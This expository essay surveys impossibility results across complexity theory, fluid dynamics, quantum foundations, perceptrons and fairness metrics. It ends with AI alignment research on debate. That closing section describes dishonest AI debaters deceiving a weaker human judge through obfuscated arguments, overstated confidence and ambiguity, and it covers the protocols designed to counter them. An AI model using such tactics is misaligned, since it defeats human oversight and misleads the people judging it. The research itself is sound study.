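Theorists also had a technique called *arithmetization* that gets past relativization. It writes 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. This turns a logical formula into a polynomial, which can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1. The courier company in the last section could use this to check a claim that a map has no route. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a false claim will almost certainly fail at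 a random point. The method uses the formula's parts, so it doesn't work on a black box. In the 1990s theorists combined it with diagonalization to prove some lower bounds that avoid both barriers.

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this combination isn't enough either. They let some of the computers use an extended oracle, which also gives the values of a polynomial that matches the original oracle. For example, an oracle that answers 1 to the input 0 and 0 to the input 1 matches 1 − x, so the extended oracle could answer −2 to the input 3. The main results proved by arithmetization still hold with these oracles. But P and NP are equal with some of them and different with others, so the same argument as in 1975 applies. A technique that settles whether P equals NP must use something about computation that these polynomials don't capture.

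In 2010, Ryan Williams found a proof that avoids all three barriers. He started with an algorithm that could tell whether certain restricted circuits ever output 1, slightly faster than by trying every input. He then supposed that small circuits of this kind could solve every problem in NEXP, a class much larger than NP. His algorithm would then let computers solve some problems faster than diagonalization had shown to be possible, so small circuits of this kind can't solve everything in NEXP. The result is still very far from settling P versus NP.

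### Using an obstruction that nobody has proved

Programmers can often show that a problem is *NP-hard* without waiting for a proof that no fast method for it exists. NP-hard means that a fast method for the problem would give a fast method for everything in NP, and they can show this by translating a known NP-complete problem into it. Suppose a courier wants a round trip that visits each of 30 towns once, using only existing two-way roads. Give each pair of towns a distance of 1 if a road joins them and 2 if it doesn't. The shortest tour then has length 30 exactly when the round trip exists. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-complete in general, so finding the shortest tour is NP-hard.

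The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, so anyone who found a way to compute the shortest tour quickly would also have solved thousands of other problems that people have failed to solve for decades. This doesn't prove that a fast method is impossible, but most programmers take it as a good reason to try a relaxation.

One relaxation is to accept a tour that is fairly short. If a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a method published by Nicos Christofides in 1976 always finds a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. In 2020 three computer scientists improved this by a tiny fraction of a percent. Others had proved in 2013 that guaranteeing a tour within about 0.8% of the shortest is NP-hard. So a better guarantee might exist somewhere between about 0.8% and 50%.

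Another option is to give up the guarantee that the program will always finish quickly. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. In 2006, for example, a team found the exact shortest tour through 85,900 points from the design of a computer chip.

Relying on an unproved obstruction is risky because it might not exist. Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps, but Karatsuba found a faster method in 1960. Complexity theorists were similarly surprised recently to learn that some computations need less memory than they had expected.

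### Tree evaluation

In 2012 Stephen Cook and four colleagues proposed a problem, *tree evaluation*, that they hoped would show that some fast computations need more than a very small amount of memory. The problem is arranged like a knockout tournament in which each entrant starts with a number. For each match, the computer looks up the two numbers in that match's table to find the number that goes through to the next round. The task is to find the number that results from the final.

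The obvious method computes the result of one half of the tournament, stores it, and then computes the other half. It does the same within each half, so it may have to store a number for every round. If there are h rounds and each number has b bits, this takes about h × b bits of memory, or about (log n)² for an input of size n.

This seems hard to avoid, because the computer still needs the first number after it has found the second. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) recounts that people thought it plausible that about (log n)² bits were necessary. A proof would have separated P from L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, which is only enough to keep track of a few positions in the input.

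#### Borrowing memory that is already full

In a series of papers from 2020 to 2024, James Cook (Stephen Cook's son) and Ian Mertz found a method that uses much less memory. It uses memory that already holds other data and restores that data afterwards.

Suppose a computer has to add x × y to a number in its memory. Two other places are available, but they already hold 7 and 4, which it will need later. Here x is 3 and y is 5, and the computer has procedures to add either one to a place in memory or subtract it again. After each step below, it multiplies the first two numbers, then adds the result to the third or subtracts it.

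| Step | First number | Second number | Change to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x and y | 10 | 9 | +90 |
| Subtract x | 7 | 9 | −63 |
| Subtract y | 7 | 4 | +28 |
| Add x again | 10 | 4 | −40 |
| Subtract x again | 7 | 4 | none |

The third number has grown by 15, which is 3 × 5, and the first two are back to 7 and 4. This works whatever they were at the start, because everything that depends on them cancels out.

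The procedure that adds x can borrow memory the same way for its own calculations, and so on down the tree. All the rounds share the same large block of memory, and each needs only a little of its own to track its progress. Cook and Mertz also turn the tables into polynomials, much as in arithmetization, so that the computer can evaluate them by adding and multiplying.

If d numbers of b bits meet in each match and there are h rounds, the obvious method needs about d × b × h bits of memory, and the new method needs about d × b + h × log(d × b). For two 1,000-bit numbers per match and 1,000 rounds, this reduces the memory from 2 million bits to about 13,000, ignoring constant factors. *On the complexity of computing Strahler numbers* (2025) gives the new bound as log n × log log n, where n is the size of the input.

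The method is slow because it keeps recalculating the same numbers. In the table, the computer works out x four times and y twice, and these repeats multiply with every round. According to *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026), a computer running the Cook–Mertz method needs more than log n bits just to keep track of such a long calculation, so the method doesn't quite put tree evaluation in L. The paper gives a faster version that uses polynomial time and about (log n)^(1+ε) bits, where ε can be any small positive number, though a smaller ε makes it slower.

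So the original conjecture could still be true, but most of the apparent reason for believing it has gone.

#### Williams's theorem

*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) applied the new method to computation in general. It divides the run of any t-step program into blocks of b steps. Computing the result of one block requires only the results of the few earlier blocks that last changed the memory it uses. These dependencies form a tree, with the last block at the top and the blocks it depends on below it. The tree has up to about t/b levels, and each result takes about b bits. Because the same block can appear many times in the tree, the computer recalculates blocks when it needs them instead of writing out the whole tree.

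With the obvious method, this saves nothing, because t/b levels of b bits each take t bits. With Cook and Mertz's method, it takes about

b + (t/b) × log b

bits. Larger blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The best choice makes them about equal, and the total is then about √(t log t).

John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant had proved the previous bound, t/log t, in 1975. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the memory falls from about 25 billion bits to about 6 million. Williams says that for decades people seem to have believed that even t^0.99 was out of reach. Some had built on this belief, including Michael Sipser, who assumed it to show how to remove randomness from certain algorithms.

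The theorem also gives a new lower bound. Theorists already knew, by diagonalization, that computers can solve more problems if they have more memory. Suppose that a computer could solve every problem that needs s bits of memory in s^1.9 steps. By Williams's theorem, it could solve them all with about s^0.95 bits, which contradicts the diagonalization result. So some of these problems must take more than s^1.9 steps. The same argument works for any exponent below 2. Earlier lower bounds for general machines had reached only about s log s.

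This is some progress towards showing that P is smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. To finish the proof, Williams would need to reduce the memory from about t^0.5 to t^ε for every positive ε. His theorem applies to Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write on long tapes, and he doesn't yet know how to extend it to computers that can jump to any place in memory, except when it is easy to calculate in advance where they will jump.

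Stephen Cook and his colleagues had hoped to separate two complexity classes by proving that tree evaluation needs a lot of memory. The algorithm that undermined this plan led to another way of separating time from memory. Williams's 2010 result also started with a better algorithm, so people who want to prove lower bounds have good reason to work on algorithms too.

### Tao's barrier for fluids

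Mathematicians have also proved a barrier for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for showing whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can undergo *blowup*, in which the speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time.

The main fact mathematicians can use is that a fluid left to itself never gains energy, but this doesn't rule out blowup. Suppose a vortex turns into one that is half as wide in every direction and twice as fast. The new vortex contains an eighth as much fluid, with four times as much energy per litre, so it has half the total energy. It also takes only a quarter as long to change again in the same way. If this continued forever, all the changes together would take only 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3, times as long as the first.

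Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, showed that a large family of methods can't rule out blowup. He replaced the part of the equation that describes how the flow acts on itself with an average over rotated and rescaled versions. The new equation has the same energy law, and the averaged part obeys nearly all the same upper bounds. Tao then constructed a flow that starts smooth and blows up under the new equation. A proof of smoothness that used only the energy law and those bounds would also apply to the new equation, where smoothness fails, so it must contain a mistake. Baker, Gill and Solovay's argument has the same form but uses an oracle instead of averaging.

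The barrier applies only to proofs of smoothness. Tao wrote that his construction suggested a possible way to make the real equations blow up, and that he was increasingly inclined to believe they do.

### What AI has done to the cost of the search

By 2026 mathematicians were getting close to constructing a blowup. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for fluids that an outside force keeps pushing. They start with a smooth flow and add small, fine ripples, which the larger flow amplifies. If the ripples are nearly a solution, the force needs only a tiny correction. They then add even finer ripples to the new flow and repeat the process. If the corrections shrink fast enough, the final force is smooth but the flow blows up.

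Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University extended this method with extensive help from AI. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) describes their results for three simpler equations, including the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Alpöge and Buckmaster also translated the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. They called their first write-up the worst in the history of mathematics and spent weeks trying to make it readable.

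On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, with a written proof and a Lean version. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that 100 of them began with the easier Euler equations and found a blowup there after roughly 50 hours. The Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours in total, and the Lean version took another 17, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. OpenAI's researchers also helped by passing ideas between groups of agents, according to Metz (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*.

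#### What the check covers

OpenAI's result allows a smooth outside force, which the official problem accepts. But the force gives whoever constructs the solution something extra to adjust, so the result leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

The Lean check is strong evidence for the theorem, but it doesn't confirm the 166-page written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a Lean proof can differ from the written one. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a short argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot corrected this to (x − 1)²(x + 1) in its translation, so Lean accepted the proof despite the error in the original.

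Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest one in Lean needs five more and sums a different series. Another bound has a substantially different proof. They accept that Lean has established the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the written proof needs ordinary peer review. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

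The result is compatible with Tao's barrier, which doesn't restrict proofs of blowup. The barrier didn't prove the result, because the averaged equation differs from the one in the result and has no outside force. But the barrier did give mathematicians a reason to spend less time on some proofs of smoothness and more on looking for a blowup.

#### Results without a force

In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that they had removed the force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists a readable proof for the Euler equations, written with Matei Coiculescu and checked in Lean. The Navier–Stokes proof also has a Lean version but still needs a proper write-up. It uses a computer to find a flow that approximately repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller sizes, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.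 Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that a key numerical calculation was still unpublished, so the Navier–Stokes result seems less secure than the Euler one. If it holds, smoothness is false in general, so no technique could have proved it.

AI has made it much easier to look for proofs and counterexamples, and Lean has made it easier to check them, but understanding them is still hard. Tao's barrier was useful to other mathematicians mainly because it explained why certain methods fail, so this difficulty matters. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances.

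An even more extreme case came in November, when Alpöge used an internal AI model to produce a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. Other mathematicians are still checking it and trying to work out its strategy.

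## How can an impossibility result mislead?

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct theorem. They may accept an assumption that is stronger than it looks, or apply the theorem to systems it doesn't cover. They may also forget that a goal nobody can meet exactly might be easy to meet approximately.

### Von Neumann and hidden variables

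Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. Some physicists hoped that particles had further properties, called *hidden variables*, that would determine each result exactly. They had a good precedent in the theory of gases, which explained statistical behaviour by the motions of unseen molecules. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that hidden variables are incompatible with quantum mechanics.

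Von Neumann's argument relies on a rule about averages. Suppose physicists prepare many particles in the same way, then measure a quantity R on some and a quantity S on others. In quantum mechanics, the average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if nobody can measure R and S together on one particle. He assumed that the rule also holds for any group of particles with the same hidden variables.

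Every particle in such a group gives the same result, so the average equals that result. The rule therefore requires the results themselves to add up. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, repeats an example from the physicist John Bell that shows why they can't. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin in direction x gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it in direction y. The sum of the two is a third quantity, which physicists can measure by turning the apparatus halfway between x and y and multiplying the result by √2. This always gives about +1.41 or −1.41, but two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2.

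However, averages can add up even when individual results don't. Suppose every electron in a group gives +1 for x. Half give +1 for y and half give −1, so the average for y is 0. Quantum mechanics predicts that about 85% will give +1.41 for the third quantity and 15% will give −1.41. The average is therefore 1, the sum of the other two averages, as the rule requires.

Hidden variables could easily produce these results. For example, each electron could carry a number from 1 to 100. Electrons numbered 50 or below would give +1 for y, and those numbered 85 or below would give +1.41 for the third quantity. The averages would be right, apart from rounding, even though the results don't add up for any individual electron.

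#### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, made essentially this objection in 1935. Mermin and Schack (2018) explain in *Homer nodded* that she accepted the rule for particles that share only a wave function, the standard quantum description, but argued that von Neumann had given no reason why it should hold within smaller groups of those particles, which physicists might distinguish by discovering a new feature. He could not simply assume that no such feature could matter, because that was what he had to prove.

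Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, reports that Hermann had sent an earlier version to several leading physicists in 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying on behalf of Niels Bohr, agreed that the mathematics alone couldn't rule out hidden variables but thought there were strong physical reasons against them. After long discussions with Werner Heisenberg, Hermann came to agree, so she accepted something close to the proof's conclusion even though she rejected the proof.

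In 1952 David Bohm published a counterexample, a hidden-variable theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion. Bub describes a particle at rest in a box with reflecting walls. Measuring its momentum gives one of two non-zero values, with equal probability, because the measurement changes the wave, and the wave changes how the particle moves. The particle didn't have that momentum before the measurement, so there is no reason to expect such results to add up.

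Bell identified the same weak assumption in 1966, without knowing about Hermann's work, and proved a better theorem. He kept the rule about averages only for quantities that people can measure together. This is much harder to doubt, because they can simply add the two results. With a more elaborate argument, he could still rule out hidden variables for any system with at least three distinguishable states. (An electron's spin has only two, so the numbered electrons are safe.)

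Bell then questioned an assumption in his own theorem, that the result of measuring one quantity doesn't depend on which other quantities people measure with it. He also asked whether every hidden-variable theory has to be *nonlocal* like Bohm's, in which what happens to one particle can instantly affect another far away. His best-known theorem shows that any hidden-variable theory that agrees with the predictions of quantum mechanics must be nonlocal. Physicists have since used the same style of argument on other assumptions. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* lists theorems about whether facts can be independent of observers and which kinds of numbers quantum theory needs.

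#### How much did von Neumann claim?

Bell told a magazine in 1988 that von Neumann's proof was "not merely false but *foolish*". Bub and Dieks think Bell misread it. If nobody can measure R and S together, it isn't obvious what R + S means. On their reading, von Neumann *defined* R + S as the quantity whose average is always the sum of the averages of R and S, so the rule was true by definition.

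Quantum mechanics represents each physical quantity by a mathematical object called an operator. Bub and Dieks say von Neumann proved that a hidden-variable theory can't represent the same quantities by the same operators, with the same relations between them. Bohm's hidden-variable theory doesn't represent them that way, so they see no conflict between it and the proof. Dieks also points out that von Neumann was fairly careful, writing that hidden variables were impossible "without changing the present theory in essential respects" and that it would be an exaggeration to say causality was finished.

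Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines R + S as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the operators for R and S. The rule about averages is then a real assumption, and physicists can drop it for groups with the same hidden variables without damaging the rest of quantum mechanics. It only has to hold when they recombine the groups. Von Neumann overlooked this option and blamed the assumptions about operators instead, so he concluded that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" if hidden variables existed.

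Acuña (2021) sides with Bub and Dieks in *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited*. *Hidden Variables* (2024) suggests that people may have taken von Neumann's analysis for an impossibility proof because of a mistranslated German word. Both sides of the dispute accept that the proof does not rule out theories like Bohm's, so they disagree mainly about how much von Neumann himself understood.

It's harder to say how much damage von Neumann's proof did. Dardashti writes that for thirty years people took it to show that hidden variables were impossible, and that it stopped a whole research programme. He quotes two physicists who still called it a "rather decisive answer" in 1963. Dieks doubts this history. He says leading physicists in the 1950s understood what von Neumann had proved, and objected to Bohm's theory because its measurements don't generally reveal properties that particles already have.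 If he is right, many of them would probably have disliked hidden variables even without the proof.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early kind of neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns from examples by adjusting its weights.

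In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what such networks can do. They showed, for instance, that perceptrons have trouble telling whether a shape is in one piece, or whether a picture contains an odd number of black dots. The smallest interesting case of the second task has two dots, each either black (1) or white (0). The network should output 1 if exactly one is black. Logicians call this function *exclusive-or*.

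Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The four possible pictures give four requirements:

| Inputs | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Because t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last row, so no weights meet all the requirements, whatever training method is used.

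One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a *hidden unit*, is enough to solve the problem. The hidden unit adds the two inputs and outputs 1 if the total is above 1.5, which happens only when both dots are black. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's output, and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. The results for the four pictures are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the network classifies all four correctly.

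The same idea works for a larger picture with n dots if the network has n hidden units. The first switches on if at least one dot is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third and continues in this way, so its total is 1 for an odd number of black dots and 0 for an even number.

The book's proofs were about networks with only one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert also suspected that adding more layers would be "sterile", but they presented this as an intuitive judgement. It wasn't unreasonable, because Rosenblatt's learning rule adjusted only the weights leading to the output, and people had no good general method for training hidden units until backpropagation became popular in the 1980s. A network may be able to compute a function even if nobody knows how to train it to. But the theorems didn't show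 that researchers would never find a training method, and today's large AI models are neural networks with many hidden layers.

#### Did the book stop neural network research?

According to a common story, *Perceptrons* proved that neural networks were a dead end, and researchers abandoned them for more than a decade. The main rival to neural networks at the time was symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that people came to read *Perceptrons* as a reason to abandon neural networks because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own funding and authority to defend. Researchers who worked on the subject interpreted the results in quite different ways. When neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official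 history.

Money seems to have been part of this. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a secondary source, says that Olazaran quotes an official at the US Office of Naval Research on how much less the office gave Rosenblatt than ARPA, another defence agency, gave symbolic AI. The contents of Olazaran (1993), *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, also suggest that the controversy ended less neatly than in the common story, with separate accounts of how it closed for Rosenblatt and for two other research groups.

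Papert (1988) complained that the standard history gave him a role in a romantic story. He retold the story's beginning as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

The book may well have made things worse for neural networks. Officials can conveniently cite a proof as the reason for a funding decision, even one they would have made anyway. But if Olazaran is right, the theorems alone don't explain why people drew such a broad conclusion from them.

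### Fairness in risk scores

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that a score used in Florida to predict reoffending wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that sold the score replied that, among defendants labelled high-risk, black and white people were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims could be true, because a score's results for two groups can be equal by one measure of fairness and very unequal by another.

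Suppose a lender uses a score to flag applicants who seem likely to default on a loan. It wants three numbers to be the same for two groups:

- the *precision*, or PPV, which is the share of flagged people who would default;
- the *false negative rate*, or FNR, which is the share of defaulters that the score misses;
- the *false positive rate*, or FPR, which is the share of people who would repay but get flagged anyway.

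Each group has 3,000 applicants. Half of group A would default, but only 30% of group B. The lender manages to get a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% for both groups. The other numbers then follow:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 1,500 | 900 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of those) | 1,050 | 630 |
| Everyone flagged, at 60% precision | 1,750 | 1,050 |
| Wrongly flagged | 700 | 420 |
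| Would repay | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

In general, if p is the share of the group that would default,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If the precision and false negative rate are the same for both groups, only the first factor can differ. It is 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B, so a person who would repay is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The lender could make the false positive rates equal, but then the precision or the false negative rate would have to differ between the groups.

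The conflict disappears in two cases: if the groups have the same default rate, or if the score is perfect and flags nobody wrongly. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) describes a closely related theorem that replaces equal precision with *calibration*. A score is calibrated if its stated risks are accurate within each group, so that 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk do default.

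#### How close can a score get?

These theorems are about exact equality, which few lenders or courts need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Andrew Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows analytically that a large set of models can satisfy seemingly incompatible fairness criteria if people relax the requirements slightly. It concludes that fairness by several measures at once is much more achievable in practice than people had believed, and offers tools for working out when and to what degree it can be achieved.

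The formula gives a rough idea of when this is plausible. The first row below is the lender's original problem, and the other rows allow differences of up to four percentage points in precision or false negatives. Each pair lists group A first.

| Default rates | Precision | False negative rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 60% and 60% | 30% and 30% | 47% and 20% |
| 50% and 30% | 62% and 58% | 32% and 28% | 42% and 22% |
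| 50% and 45% | 62% and 58% | 30% and 30% | 43% and 41% |
| 50% and 30% | 92% and 88% | 10% and 10% | 8% and 5% |

With the original default rates and a mediocre score, small concessions hardly help. They work if the default rates are close together or the score is much more accurate. So Bell and colleagues' conclusion is credible for some problems, but it doesn't mean every lender can nearly meet all three criteria. The formula only shows which combinations of numbers are consistent, and a lender's data may not be good enough to achieve them.

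People also have to decide which differences are small enough to accept, since no theorem can determine that. If each group included 100,000 people who would repay, a gap of three percentage points would mean 3,000 more people wrongly flagged in one group than in the other.

Other definitions of fairness also conflict. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* proves new impossibility results for policies that distribute help. For example, suppose a housing programme reduces homelessness from 40% to 30% in one group and from 20% to 15% in another. The programme looks equally effective for both groups in relative terms, because both rates fall by a quarter, but the first group's rate falls by ten percentage points and the second's by only five.

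### What to check before giving up

Dardashti argues that a new no-go theorem in physics is best understood at first as a "go theorem", because each of its assumptions is a possible place to look for a way forward. If people try the alternatives and none works, they have better reason to accept that the goal is impossible.

His examples may make this sound too hopeful, since most are theorems that somebody later got around. He also thinks that people disagree less about what a theorem implies in mathematics than in physics. But the theorems about perceptrons and risk scores are pure mathematics, and people still overestimated their reach when applying them to research programmes and lending decisions.

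These cases suggest some questions to ask about any impossibility result:

- **What does each assumption apply to?** A rule may be well established for familiar cases but only a guess about new ones. Von Neumann's rule looked safe because it was true of every quantum state that physicists knew. Trying it on a simple made-up theory, like the one with numbered electrons, exposes the problem quickly.
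- **Does the proof also depend on assumptions that nobody listed?** Dardashti thinks physicists pay too little attention to the mathematics they use to represent a problem, because experiments can rarely show that no other mathematics would do. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that physicists can't simulate neutrinos and similar particles on a grid of points. Others later found a way to do it by giving the grid an extra dimension.
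- **What is the smallest change that would escape the theorem?** For exclusive-or, it was one hidden unit. It's then worth asking separately whether anyone knows how to build or train the new system.
- **Where does the proof stop and the author's opinion begin?** Von Neumann added that there was "no reason and no excuse" to keep talking about causality in nature. Like Minsky and Papert's doubts about more layers, this was a judgement about where research was heading, and it needed its own evidence.
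- **How badly does the goal fail?** Realistic numbers can show whether people would have to accept a large compromise or one they would barely notice.
- **Why did anyone want the goal?** Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, distinguishes between explaining quantum results and building a classical machine that reproduces them. Some theorems that rule out certain explanations have no force against the machine. Its parts can send each other signals, for instance, which an explanation based on local causes may have to forbid.
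- **Has anyone seriously tried to get around it, and what did they have to give up?** Bohm escaped von Neumann's proof, but his theory is nonlocal, which many physicists would consider a high price. In other cases, hardly anyone tries. Dardashti notes that the three groups who got around the 1967 theorem about merging symmetries were all working on something else, and none of their first papers mentioned it.

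## What has the method produced in AI alignment?

ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge is unfinished, but two other lines of alignment research, debate and the shutdown problem, have produced more. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge who is weaker than they are. The shutdown problem is to build a useful agent that lets people switch it off but doesn't try to get them to. In both, researchers designed later proposals to address the failures of earlier ones.

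### Debate with unlimited debaters

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers, which doesn't work if people can't tell whether an answer is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate each other. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a person picks the winner. For example, one system, Alice, recommends Alaska for a holiday, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point, not compare every fact about both places. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

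Irving and colleagues compared debate with complexity classes. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in P, and can answer questions in NP if an AI supplies a proof. If two perfect debaters take polynomially many turns, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to split her count, so she says 95 are below 500 and 75 are above. Bob knows the second number is wrong and challenges it, so Alice has to split that count again. After about ten rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A dispute over the number of primes with up to 300 digits would take only about 1,000 rounds to settle.

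Irving and colleagues called these comparisons "analogies only", because real AI systems aren't perfect debaters. They also ran one small experiment, in which the judge was a program that received only four or six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on debates with people in all the roles. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules each time:

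| What the dishonest debater did | How the rules changed |
|---|---|
| Avoided giving precise answers | Debaters must state separate claims and objections |
| Said something ambiguous and chose its meaning later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know what happened next |
| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Claimed to be 99.99% sure of something 98% likely, and so won 98% of the time | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities |

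The saved copies also extended the theoretical result from PSPACE to NEXP. But then Barnes and Christiano found a problem that they couldn't fix.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows its factors. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If they pick one claim and split its range again, they have the same problem. By the time they reach a range small enough for the judge to check, it almost certainly contains no factors, so the dishonest debater seems to be right.

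The honest debater can argue that the quick test is reliable, but the opponent can reply that some step of that argument must be wrong, without saying which. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They thought a judge could probably tell the two arguments apart in this case, since a proof about a primality test looks nothing like a search for factors. But they found that debaters could make equally confusing arguments for all the physics questions they studied, including one about icebergs.

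A debater can also use a general recipe to defend a false answer. The debater supports the answer with a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that the answer is easy to defend. If an argument built like this has 1,000 steps and one fatal mistake, a judge who checks ten random steps will miss the mistake 99% of the time.

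The 1,000-step argument would fail against the perfect debaters assumed in 2018, because Bob could always find the mistake. If both debaters have only polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano expected debate to be reliable only for questions in MA, those with a short proof that a randomized checker can verify. MA is a much smaller class than NEXP. Barnes and Christiano thought judges could still trust an argument if it was small enough to check, or if it would still hold despite a few mistakes. Later researchers built protocols around both exceptions.

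### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed the first exception in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Suppose an AI drafts a long legal contract. One debater writes out why every passage is correct, in steps a person could check. The other points to a bad step, and the judge reads only that step. Brown-Cohen et al. proved that the honest debater can win with polynomial effort, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is.

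This defeats the trick with RSA-2048, because the dishonest debater would have to write out an impossibly long search for factors. But it also excludes honest debaters who can't put their reasons into steps, such as experts who recognize the answer from experience.

The theorem also needed two debaters. A single untrustworthy program can use arithmetization to convince a weak checker, but arithmetization doesn't work on a black box, which here is human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got around this by having a second program look for mistakes in the first one's argument.

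### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting claims, but no longer relied on the honest side to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that subclaim. A person judges the final subclaim. Alice scores points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, with more for a larger error, and loses points if she is wrong. She can also score if Bob's new estimates don't fit his earlier ones.

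Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and knows that one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from obfuscating.

The theorem requires more than this example suggests:

- The question must have a proof that people could check, whichever answer is right, and the proof must split repeatedly into smaller claims until a person can judge them.
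- When Alice is honest, she must know the correct answer to every subclaim she might have to defend.
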